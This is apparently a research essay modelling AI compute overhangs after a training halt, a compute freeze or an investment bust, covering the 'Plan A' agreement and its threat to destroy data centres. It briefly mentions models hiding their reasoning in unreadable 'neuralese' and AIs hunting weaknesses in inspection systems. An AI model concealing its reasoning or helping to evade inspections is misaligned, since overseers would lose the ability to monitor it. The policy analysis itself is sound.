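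Davidson's "almost immediately" is probably too strong, and a delay of weeks or a few months seems more realistic. A defector can read about a new model design in an afternoon, but it still has to train a model that uses it, and methods that work in small tests often need adjusting in large ones. Other improvements depend on large collections of training tasks or on software written for particular chips, which take time to build even when someone has published a description.

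Unlike chips, algorithms cost almost nothing to store and never wear out. If the agreement fails and each side destroys the other's data centres, the published methods will still exist.

### Experiments take time

The most direct reply to Davidson's figures is that extra chips can't shorten some steps of research, such as the wait for a long experiment to finish. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, which Davidson co-wrote, makes a similar point, giving time lags as a reason to doubt that an explosion would be extremely sudden.

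A small calculation shows how much this could matter. If f is the number of days in the original one-year explosion that no amount of compute can shorten, and s is the speed-up of everything else, then the explosion takes

f + (365 − f) / s days

If a tenth of the year, about 37 days, consists of such waiting, the explosion takes about 50 days in 2033 and 37 days in 2040 with Davidson's speed-ups. With an exponent of 0.5, it takes about 69 days in 2033 and 40 in 2040. The exponent hardly matters by 2040 because nearly all the time is waiting. With Davidson's speed-ups and only one week of waiting, the 2040 explosion takes about seven and a half days, compared with 14 hours if there is no waiting.

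The value of f is unknown and could shrink. Very capable AIs might predict the results of long experiments from short ones, or find research methods that involve less waiting. But to finish a year's work in a day, they would have to find such shortcuts for almost every slow step at the very start. That seems unlikely, so Davidson's figure for 2040 is better read as an upper limit than a forecast. His figure for 2033 is easier to believe. An explosion that took 50 days instead of a year would still be very abrupt.

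### Is extra compute worth the risk?

Another reply is that the explosion would be faster but not more dangerous overall. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario on the forum LessWrong, argues that the risk depends on how much people know about aligning AI (making it act as they intend) when the explosion starts, and that a halt gives researchers more years to learn this. The review adds that an explosion won't automatically run at the highest possible speed, since both people and AIs can influence its pace.

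The point about knowledge is good, particularly if the agreement holds for most of its planned length. If it collapses in 2033, researchers will have had only three extra years, and the explosion could already be 10 to 25 times faster. The point about pace is weaker, because a collapse would probably start a race in which people would have little reason to go slowly.

Compute may also make the AIs safer. Many of today's models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, and people or other AIs can read it for signs of deception. A developer with plenty of compute can reach a given level of capability by making such a model larger, while one with little compute has more reason to use efficient methods that hide the reasoning, such as letting the model reason in strings of numbers that nobody can read, called neuralese.

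Davidson agrees that this is a major advantage of Plan A. He still leans towards limiting chip-making at first and raising capability slowly through software, though he isn't sure which approach is safer. He argues that developers will eventually have to learn to align models that use neuralese, and that they could do so with less compute available.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about how likely the agreement is to fail. If it holds, the extra compute brings safer models and a richer world, and nobody uses it for a race. Plan A relies on a threat to keep the agreement from failing.

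### The threat to destroy a defector's data centres

The paper calls this threat Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of the Chinese military, and its chips would stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted permission from China. China would put its data centres in Canada on the same terms. If either country broke the agreement, the other would withdraw permission and destroy its rival's data centres.

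If the threat to destroy chips were carried out in full, most of the overhang would disappear, because each country would keep only a protected reserve about as large as its stock before the agreement. An intelligence explosion after that would start with roughly the compute of 2030, although the published algorithms would still make it faster than one in 2030.

Davidson raised the overhang in his comments on a draft of the paper. He accepts that this threat is the paper's answer, but he has three doubts about it.

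Davidson is unsure that inspectors would notice a violation in time. If an intelligence explosion takes two weeks, a delay of several days could let the defector copy its new models and algorithms to a safe place before the bombs arrive. The defector might also have millions of expert-level AIs looking for weaknesses in the inspection system. Davidson suggests that AI systems everywhere should refuse to help with this.

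Even if the other side discovers a violation, Davidson doubts that it could destroy the data centres quickly enough. The defector might already have disabled the shutdown mechanism in its chips and sent troops to defend the sites. He proposes keeping each country's forces well away from its own data centres. The problem gets harder when a third power catches up. If Europe kept some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, neither country could stop a European violation alone, and China and Europe could break the agreement together.

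His greatest worry is that a government able to destroy the data centres would choose not to. A country that destroys its rival's data centres can expect to lose its own, so the fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks works against the plan here.

If the United States breaks the agreement, China can destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or leave the American ones alone and join the race. Destroying them might not improve China's position. Davidson notes that China would have more than half as much compute as the United States in 2040 under the plan, but only a tenth as much if both sides were left with only their protected reserves.

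The plan would also put an enormous amount of wealth at risk. A defector that kept its chip factories could soon rebuild, and one that kept its robots could soon build new factories. The plan therefore also places factories and robots where the other side can destroy them, and by the late 2030s they would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia has already persuaded the American government to relax limits on chip exports, where far less money was at stake. One possible remedy he mentions is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval, but this would create a new danger.

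One reader of Davidson's Forethought essay replied that good enough methods for checking how chips are used would solve most of these problems. Better checks would help with detection. So would the fixed waiting times in research, because a government that has 37 days to act can still act after losing three of them. Neither would make a government willing to wreck its own economy, so the last doubt is the hardest to answer. The threat could still deter a cautious government that saw even a modest chance of retaliation, but it has to keep working for a decade, under several presidents, while the reward for cheating grows.

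### Would companies keep buying chips?

All these calculations assume that chip production continues. Demand for training helps pay for that production, so a ban on frontier training might shrink the overhang it is expected to create.

In Plan A, demand for running AI easily makes up for any lost demand for training. By the time the governments hold the ceiling in place, AI can do most office work, and companies will pay for as much of it as they can get. *Plan A by AI 2040* puts the scenario's American limit for 2032 at the equivalent of 5 billion H100s. Buyers want even more than that, though it is 25 times the world's stock three years earlier.

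A halt that began today would be different, but much of the demand for chips would still remain, since the leading developers probably hold less than half of the world's AI compute. If frontier development accounted for half of all chip purchases and a ban removed that half, while the other half kept growing fivefold a year, the ban would set growth back by only about five months.

The other half is less certain to keep growing so fast. Companies order chips now for the models they expect to have in a few years, and a ban would lower those expectations. One reader of the scenario observed that the largest cloud companies spent $148.4 billion on capital investment in the first quarter of 2026, while Anthropic's revenue in May was running at about $47 billion a year. The comparison is rough because Anthropic is only one of the companies using these data centres, but investors are paying for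 a good deal of growth that hasn't happened yet.

According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks that even AI frozen at today's level would change the world as much as the internet did, but he expects this to take about 20 years. That pace makes steady chip purchases seem more likely than a fivefold increase every year. If the stock of chips only doubled each year, it would be 8 times as large after three years instead of about 100 times. By Davidson's method, an explosion would then be about 4 times faster instead of 25 times.

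Investors might react even more strongly to the announcement, and a bad enough stock-market crash would turn the training halt into an investment bust. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, a reader guessed that Plan A would cause a crash 30 to 50% as large as the one that would follow a decision to dismantle the chip industry, because the plan begins with a temporary shutdown and nobody would know what governments would allow next. Another reader thought this estimate was too high. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect funding to collapse in the next few years, since it thinks AI companies are close to automating large parts of office work, but that forecast assumes the companies are still free to improve their models.

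Chips also wear out, after about five years according to a reader in the same discussion, but this does little to limit what a long halt could store up while production is growing. Even at the slower rate that Davidson assumes after 2034, the stock increases tenfold in five years, so chips older than that can make up no more than a tenth of it. Wear would begin to use up the overhang only if production stopped.

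The size of the overhang therefore depends on how useful AI already is when the halt begins. If governments stopped frontier training before AI could do most office work, chip purchases would probably grow more slowly and leave less compute for a later race. Plan A caps AI at the point where it is most profitable to run and most able to improve itself, so the incentive to build chips and the danger of using them for research would be near their highest.

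## What builds up when compute itself stops growing?

A compute freeze is the reverse of a training halt. The stock of chips stops growing while researchers keep looking for better algorithms.

Most algorithmic improvements would leave no overhang. Suppose a lab finds, in the second year of a freeze, a way to train the same model with half the compute. It can use that method on its existing chips in the next training run. The progress happens during the freeze, so none of it is left for afterwards. The methods banned under Plan A are different because companies aren't allowed to use them.

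A freely available algorithm adds to an overhang only if its full benefit requires more than the frozen amount of compute.

### Algorithms that need scale

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design in which each input activates only part of the model, might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. If compute froze at the lower level, researchers might hardly notice the method, and its benefit would appear later, as training runs grew.

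Gundlach and colleagues investigated how much past progress was of this kind. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had earlier estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and attributed only about a fifth of that gain, on a log scale, to the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed. At small scale, all the improvements they tested, including the transformer, together made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for other improvements raised the total to about 76 times.

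The transformer's advantage grows with compute, however. When the researchers extended this pattern from their test models, which had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to the training runs of 2023, the total gain came to about 3,360-fold:

- 352-fold from the switch to the transformer
- 3.7-fold from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data
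- 2.6-fold from everything else

The same inventions were therefore worth less than 100-fold in a tiny training run and more than 3,000-fold in a large one.

Their figures also allow an estimate of how large an overhang one invention could leave. When training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the transformer's advantage grows by about 63% a year. If compute had frozen in 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the transformer, labs would have gained about 77-fold in efficiency straight away. The freeze would have stored up only the further 19-fold gain from six years of growth at 63%. To use all of that gain, labs would have needed nearly 5,000 times as much compute as they had in 2017.

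So an algorithm of this kind can't cause a jump by itself. It makes each additional chip more valuable, and its benefit arrives only as fast as the chips do. Such algorithms also seem to be rare. Gundlach and colleagues identified two from an eleven-year period, so researchers might find one or none during a freeze of a few years.

### A model in which research needs compute

Researchers use compute to test ideas as well as to apply them. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method that helps a lot at scale may show little benefit in a small experiment, or even make the model worse. A freeze could therefore prevent researchers from recognising some of the algorithms that would have formed an overhang.

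Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker go further in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic research. It begins with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is the compute used for experiments. In the first equation, the time horizon depends on effective compute. The second gives the speed of algorithmic progress. The exponent λ measures how much running more experiments helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve.

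If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency settles into growth at λ/β times that rate. The growth of the time horizon is then

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + λ/β × growth of E)

where γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon from a 1% rise in effective compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, everything on the right is proportional to the growth of compute. Halving that growth halves the growth of the time horizon, and a permanent freeze eventually reduces it to almost nothing.

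This works as a forecast only if γ stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, so if γ is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the families across 30 data points, or 95% after they adjusted for models with an inefficient balance of size and data. They don't regard this as decisive, partly because the line flattens a little at the top.

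The test is also limited to the first equation, which describes what compute does for a model when the algorithms stay the same. The claim that matters most for a freeze, that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute, is in the second equation. Whitfill and colleagues assume this claim because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple.

They also forecast the effect of OpenAI's spending plans, which implied that its compute would grow more slowly from about 2028. On that path, AI would reach a time horizon of one month in 2033, rather than in 2029, as it would if compute kept to its trend. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the delay was seven years.

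Progress has since been much faster than either date implies. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report new measurements from METR, the non-profit that created the time-horizon measure. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, and the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in the trend behind the 2029 date. At the new pace, AI would reach one month of work, or about 167 hours, around September 2027.

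In the model, the time horizon can grow twice as fast only if compute grows about twice as fast. But METR also studied Anthropic's recent acceleration, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that its researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Something else, probably research labour, must matter too. This counts against a strict link between compute and progress, but it doesn't refute the claim about slowdowns, because the slowdown hasn't happened yet.

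### Three years of frozen compute

Suppose algorithms become three times more efficient every year before the freeze. If research continues unaffected, they will be 27 times more efficient (3 × 3 × 3) after three years of the freeze.

In the model, the gain is smaller. With experimental compute fixed, the solution of the second equation is

efficiency after t years = (1 + β × g × t)^(1/β)

where g is the growth rate at the start of the freeze. For a threefold yearly gain, g is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10. With β = 1, the gain after three years is 1 + 3 × 1.10, or about 4.3-fold. Each year then adds the same amount instead of multiplying what came before, so efficiency rises 2.1-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third.

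The last column of the table compares these gains with progress before the freeze, when compute grew fivefold and algorithms threefold each year.

| Research during the freeze | Efficiency gain in three years | Time the same progress took before |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | 27-fold | 15 months |
| β = 0.5 | 7-fold | 9 months |
| β = 1 | 4.3-fold | 6.5 months |
| β = 2 | 2.8-fold | 4.5 months |

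Even if the freeze doesn't harm research, progress falls to about 40% of its old speed because compute is no longer growing. A different method gives a similar answer. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale, on which the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. They estimate that if training compute had stayed fixed, algorithms alone would have added about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5). This estimate also assumes that researchers would have kept finding new methods at the same rate.

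### How much compute past discoveries needed

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides some direct evidence on that assumption. Barnett catalogued 36 improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the original researchers used for each. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, and about the same share would have been possible on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

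The inventors of the transformer, which is in the catalogue, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips that are long out of date. So the algorithm that gained most from scale in Gundlach and colleagues' study came from a very small experiment. That was enough for researchers to see that the transformer was promising, though they needed larger training runs to find out how promising.

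Barnett's figures understate how much compute research takes. They omit failed experiments and most of the later work that confirmed each method in large models. They also exclude the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and everything developers do to a model after pretraining. The catalogue counts every improvement equally, so a minor adjustment has the same weight as the transformer.

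On the other hand, the limits that Barnett considered are far tighter than a freeze. A lab whose compute stopped growing today would still have vastly more than eight chips, though its research could eventually outgrow them. Among improvements that needed significant compute, the amount needed rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, a typical one in 2028 would need 10²⁴ FLOP, still 10 to 100 times less than a frontier training run used in 2025. Two and a half to five years later, a typical one would need as much as that entire 2025 run.

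A lab tests many ideas at once, so it would notice a shortage earlier than that. But some of the increase probably happened because researchers had plenty of chips and saw no reason to economise. Barnett expects that in a shortage they would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that need less compute. Labs could use most of those methods immediately, which would make the overhang smaller still.

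This suggests that a freeze would do little harm to research in the first year or two, but more as time went on. The three-year gain would then lie between the model's 4.3-fold and the full 27-fold.

More efficient algorithms also help people who have few chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train. After a 27-fold gain in efficiency, 370 chips could do the work of 10,000, and after a 4.3-fold gain, about 2,300 could. The leaders would have better models by then, but a capability that was dangerous at the start of the freeze would be within reach of many more groups. Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and argues that governments wanting to hold AI back for more than a few months would probably have to restrict research as well as compute.

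### Chinese labs under American chip controls

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so Chinese labs offer a partial test of how research proceeds when compute is scarce. Barnett (2025) predicts that these controls won't slow algorithmic progress in China, because Chinese labs already have enough hardware for the kinds of experiments that produced past improvements.

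The results so far fit that prediction. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was among the best open models when it came out in December 2024. DeepSeek's own researchers had developed 5 of the 17 improvements that Barnett catalogued for the model, although he warns that developers tend to cite their own work, so this share is probably too high. *The Closing Window* lists the Kimi models, from the Chinese company Moonshot, among the top open models of 2026.

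However, the controls never froze China's supply. Chinese labs kept the chips they had, bought weaker ones that the rules allowed and, in some cases, used smuggled ones. They could also read research from foreign labs with far more compute. In a worldwide freeze, no lab could draw on new ideas that others had already tested at such scale. China's experience is therefore good evidence that labs with limited compute can adopt and refine known methods, but weaker evidence that the whole field would keep making discoveries at its usual rate.

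### Why the thaw would be gradual

The chips are already there when a training halt ends, but after a freeze on compute growth, companies still have to make more chips and build data centers to run them. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year of lead time between planning a new model and releasing it, because larger projects require kinds of construction that take longer.

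| What a lab needs | Scale of investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Chips of its own | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

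These are typical times, and a determined builder can work faster. Elon Musk's company xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Epoch AI notes that developers could apply for permits before they have funding, and that governments could pay to speed up construction, but it doesn't expect these measures to remove the delay.

How quickly compute growth resumes after a freeze depends on what caused the freeze. If a war destroyed the leading chip factories, replacing them would take four or five years. If a government had banned new data centres, building could resume within a year or two of the ban's repeal. But if factories had kept making chips that nobody was allowed to plug in, a stockpile would have built up like the one left by a training halt, and it would become usable as fast as builders could house and power the chips.

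A freeze that affects only one country could end much faster. If the United States dropped its controls, Chinese labs could rent chips abroad almost immediately and buy more within months. They might catch up with the frontier suddenly, though the frontier itself wouldn't jump.

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, research would also restart slowly. During the freeze, researchers would have used up the ideas they could find with their existing compute, so they would need more compute to find the next ones. If compute immediately returned to fivefold annual growth after the three-year freeze with β = 1, algorithmic efficiency would rise only 1.5-fold in the first year, 2-fold in the second and 2.5-fold in the third, gradually approaching its old threefold rate. Effective compute would grow about 7-fold in the first year, compared with 15-fold a year before the freeze.

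If researchers had discovered an algorithm during the freeze that needs scale and matters as much as the transformer, it would make up some of the difference. With compute growing fivefold in a year, the algorithm's advantage would increase by about 75% and effective compute would grow about 13-fold, which is still slower than before the freeze. If the freeze hadn't harmed research at all, the same discovery would raise growth to about 26-fold, a fifth faster than the old rate on a logarithmic scale. This estimate is generous because the old rate already included some benefits of scale.

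So progress after an ordinary freeze is likely to be slow, or at most slightly faster than normal. Labs can recover the 125-fold growth in compute they missed during those three years only if factories later produce chips faster than the old trend.

### An explosion during the freeze

All of this assumes that people, or AIs that work at a similar pace, do the research. If AIs could do it much faster, the abrupt change might come while compute was still frozen. This would be a software-only intelligence explosion, and it wouldn't need an overhang.

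In *Takeoff Forecast*, part of the AI Futures Project's earlier *AI 2027* scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) forecast AI progress assuming that training compute stops growing in March 2027, when an AI first matches the best human programmers at AI research while working far faster. They estimate how long human researchers alone would take to reach each further milestone, and then how much AIs would speed up that work.

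| Milestone | Median date | Human-only time to the next milestone | Speed-up of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 19 years | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 95 years | 250 times |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | – | 2,000 times |

For example, people would take 19 years to get from the second milestone to the third, but AIs that speed up the work between 25 and 250 times would take about four months. The forecast does allow for slow experiments. The first AI writes code about 100 times faster than people but speeds up research overall only fivefold, because it has to wait for results.

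The forecast's 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, and Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a warning that it relies heavily on intuition. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, by contrast, progress would almost stop if compute stayed frozen. The disagreement is mainly about how far extra researchers can make up for a lack of extra experiments.

An appendix to Whitfill and colleagues' paper shows what this disagreement depends on. It adds research labour, L, to the second equation:

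dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

Here α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labour compared with experiments. Suppose AIs do all the research, and better algorithms let the same chips run proportionally more of them. Then L rises in step with A. If E is frozen, the equation becomes

growth rate of A ∝ A^(αλ − β)

When αλ is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and progress accelerates without any new chips. When αλ is less than β, progress slows. Eth and Davidson (2025) similarly ask, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, whether the returns to software research are greater or less than one.

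Past progress gives a rough estimate of λ/β, and the possible range includes both an explosion and no explosion. If research labour and experimental compute had both grown fivefold a year, a threefold yearly gain from algorithms would make λ/β about 0.7, which is too low for an explosion whatever the value of α. With Anson Ho's best guess of a tenfold gain, λ/β is about 1.4, and an explosion happens if α is above 0.7. Research labour has probably grown more slowly than compute, which would raise the ratio and make an explosion easier.

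The best recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team examined internal data on models, compute and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year.

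The estimate is rough. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

Forecasters still take AI's acceleration of AI research seriously. Cotra writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that, by simple extrapolation, superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI is speeding up research about five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

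Davidson is more cautious in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He thinks the assessment is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Extra research labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress, so a shortage of compute doesn't cancel most of the benefit from the start, though it could still become serious later. Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, he expects full automation to make it two or three times faster.

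His caution applies even more to a freeze, because Anthropic's compute was growing throughout the period METR studied. That growth let its AI researchers run more experiments. In a freeze, a rapidly growing number of AI researchers would share a fixed number of chips, so each would have less compute for testing ideas. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses this problem for methods like the transformer, whose benefits only become clear at large scale.

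AIs may also lack the judgement to choose the right experiments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations of AI in METR's November tests, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Good judgement would matter more if chips were scarce, because a badly chosen experiment would take the place of a better one.

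If an explosion began during a freeze, it would be slower than one after a long training halt, because there would be no stockpile of extra chips to speed it up. An explosion that would have taken a year at the start of the freeze would still take about a year later on, or somewhat less if algorithms had improved by then.

Davidson doubts that algorithms of this kind would do much to prevent an explosion. He guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs grow too little in that time for scale to distort the results much. The companies have the data to settle the question, and he has asked them to publish it.

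## What does an investment bust leave behind?

When funding collapses, companies can no longer afford to use the chips they already have, and they stop ordering new ones. The stock of spare chips is therefore largest at the start of the bust and, apart from deliveries already on the way, can only shrink after that. A training halt differs because it starts with few spare chips and adds more every year.

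### Spending and borrowing in late 2026

The biggest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Bank of England estimates in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank puts the hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments above $4 trillion and expects AI businesses to need even more finance in 2027. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half the money coming from outside investors and lenders, mostly as debt.

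Some of the borrowing is hard to trace. The Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* describes "shadow borrowing" that works much like debt but mostly stays off companies' balance sheets. For example, a separate company might borrow to build a data centre while a hyperscaler guarantees the lease. Nvidia also finances infrastructure built around its own chips, according to CNA's *Global AI stocks sink as Nvidia CEO's exit deepens sector concerns* (2026). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warns that trouble in one area has become more likely to spread to others.

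The November sell-off in AI shares was far from a funding collapse, but it shows how one could begin. The shares plunged on 5 November, two days after American voters rejected data centres (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*). The bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30% of the data-centre capacity due to open in the United States in 2028 (Reuters, 2026, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*). The cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reached a record high. By late November, share prices had partly recovered, and companies had continued to borrow heavily.

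### Cancelled orders and cheap chips

In a bust, lenders would refuse to renew loans and companies would cancel chip orders. Some data centre owners would go bankrupt, and their chips would pass to whoever still had cash. Alex Davis, a venture capitalist, thinks the most exposed companies are "speculative landlords", who build data centres in the hope of finding tenants (Fortune, 2025). Hyperscalers that own and use their data centres are safer.

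The chip rental market had a mild version of this in November 2026. Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's best chips fell by 30 to 40% within weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). The Chinese report attributes the drop to new American export controls, which left extra chips in the United States, and to more expensive financing and delays in building data centres. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* calls the result "a sudden overhang of supply". Some AI companies have also begun to resell rented capacity that sits idle between training runs (Faisal, *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, 2026).

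Rental prices are a noisy measure, though. The hourly price of Nvidia's B200 chip on one rental platform fell by only 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. For the older H100, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found advertised rates of $3.53 an hour in a month when deals averaged $2.74. 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) reported that H100 rents had risen by almost 60% in the year to late November, even though Nvidia's shares had lost nearly half their value since October.

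Even in a severe bust, few working chips would be switched off. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs about 11 cents an hour. Renters were paying $3.28 an hour in September 2026, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). If staff, repairs and other running costs brought the total to three times the electricity cost, or about 33 cents an hour, the rent would have to fall by almost 90% before the owner would do better to switch the chip off. At rents just above that level, an owner who had borrowed to buy the chip could not repay the loan from the rent, but a new owner who had paid very little for it could make a profit.

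Most of the chips would probably go on running existing models. In Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, the economist Shane Greenstein doubts that AI data centres would be much use for anything but AI, because their chips suit few other tasks and many sites are far from users. One reader replied that distance hardly matters for a chatbot. A signal takes about 51 milliseconds to travel from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT takes around 530 milliseconds to start answering. Remote sites could therefore keep serving customers after their builders had failed, and could also be used for training if someone could pay for it.

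Anyone who buys cheap chips after a bust still needs people who know how to use them. After the dotcom crash, many skilled developers were looking for work and would accept lower salaries. A surviving AI lab might likewise be able to hire whole teams after a bust. But if researchers left the field for several years, the buyer would have to relearn how to manage very large training runs.

### How long the chips stay useful

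Chips can lose their economic value long before they break. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* gives them a useful life of only one to three years because newer chips improve so quickly. That estimate assumes that newer chips keep arriving and that companies can afford them, but either assumption might fail in a bust.

Epoch AI has measured how long chip designs remain in use for the largest training runs. Among five designs from Nvidia's V100 onwards, the last frontier model trained on each chip appeared a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. A chip bought two years after its design was released would therefore typically have less than two years left at the frontier. These figures come from a boom, and old designs would stay competitive for longer if few companies could afford new ones.

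Physical wear is slower. Titan, an American government supercomputer, used 18,688 graphics chips for nearly seven years. Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020) found in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* that the chips' reliability depended on how well the machine removed their heat. Engineers had to carry out three rounds of repairs. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* reports that in the best-cooled part of the machine, over 95% of the chips survived for three years, and from just over 60% to more than 90% survived for six, depending on their position.

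Modern AI chips run hotter than Titan's did, so they may fail sooner, but companies evidently expect many of them to last. CoreWeave has signed contracts that run into 2029 for Nvidia's A100, a 2020 design, according to the Tom's Hardware article *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Goedecke expects data centres to keep old chips for six years or longer if money becomes scarce. Chips that are switched off probably last longer, since heat causes much of the damage.

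Old chips use more electricity to do the same work. Goedecke cites a claim that Nvidia's B100 draws twice as much electricity as an A100 and does five times as much work. If so, a training run on A100s would use 2.5 times as much electricity as the same run on B100s. This matters little when electricity is a small part of the cost, but it matters a lot when a site has a fixed supply of power, because A100s could do only 40% as much work as B100s with that supply.

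### Pooling every chip into one run

Suppose that when funding collapses, the world has 10 million usable AI chips of the same kind, and the largest training run so far used a million of them. Nobody buys any more chips. When the bust ends, one buyer gains control of the whole fleet and uses it for a single run of the same length. That run can be at most ten times as large as the previous record.

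If training compute had been growing fourfold a year, a tenfold increase would have taken about 20 months (4^(20/12) ≈ 10). The next table shows the effect of a longer bust, assuming a tenth of the remaining chips fail each year. Sizes are multiples of the largest run before the bust.

| Length of bust | Run on the old trend | Whole fleet pooled | Half the fleet pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 | 9 | 4.5 |
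| 2 years | 16 | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| 3 years | 64 | 7.3 | 3.6 |
| 5 years | 1,024 | 5.9 | 3.0 |

After a one-year bust, the pooled run would be more than twice as large as the old trend predicts for that date. After a bust of about a year and a half it would match the trend, and after three years it would be only about a ninth of the predicted size. In the three-year case, pooling would recover about 17 months of lost growth, leaving the run 19 months behind. In a training halt, by contrast, a fleet growing fivefold a year would be 125 times larger after three years.

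A single tenfold step would still be abrupt for anyone watching the largest models, even if it fell well short of the old trend. But it could happen only once, because the buyer would then be using every chip in the world and would have to wait for factories to make more. Better methods found during the bust could get more out of the old chips, although fewer people would be paid to look for them.

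The result depends heavily on the share of the fleet that the largest run used. If it used only a fiftieth, pooling the whole fleet would allow a fiftyfold jump, worth about 34 months of growth. If data centres already under construction doubled the fleet, the tenfold limit would become twentyfold, or about 26 months of growth.

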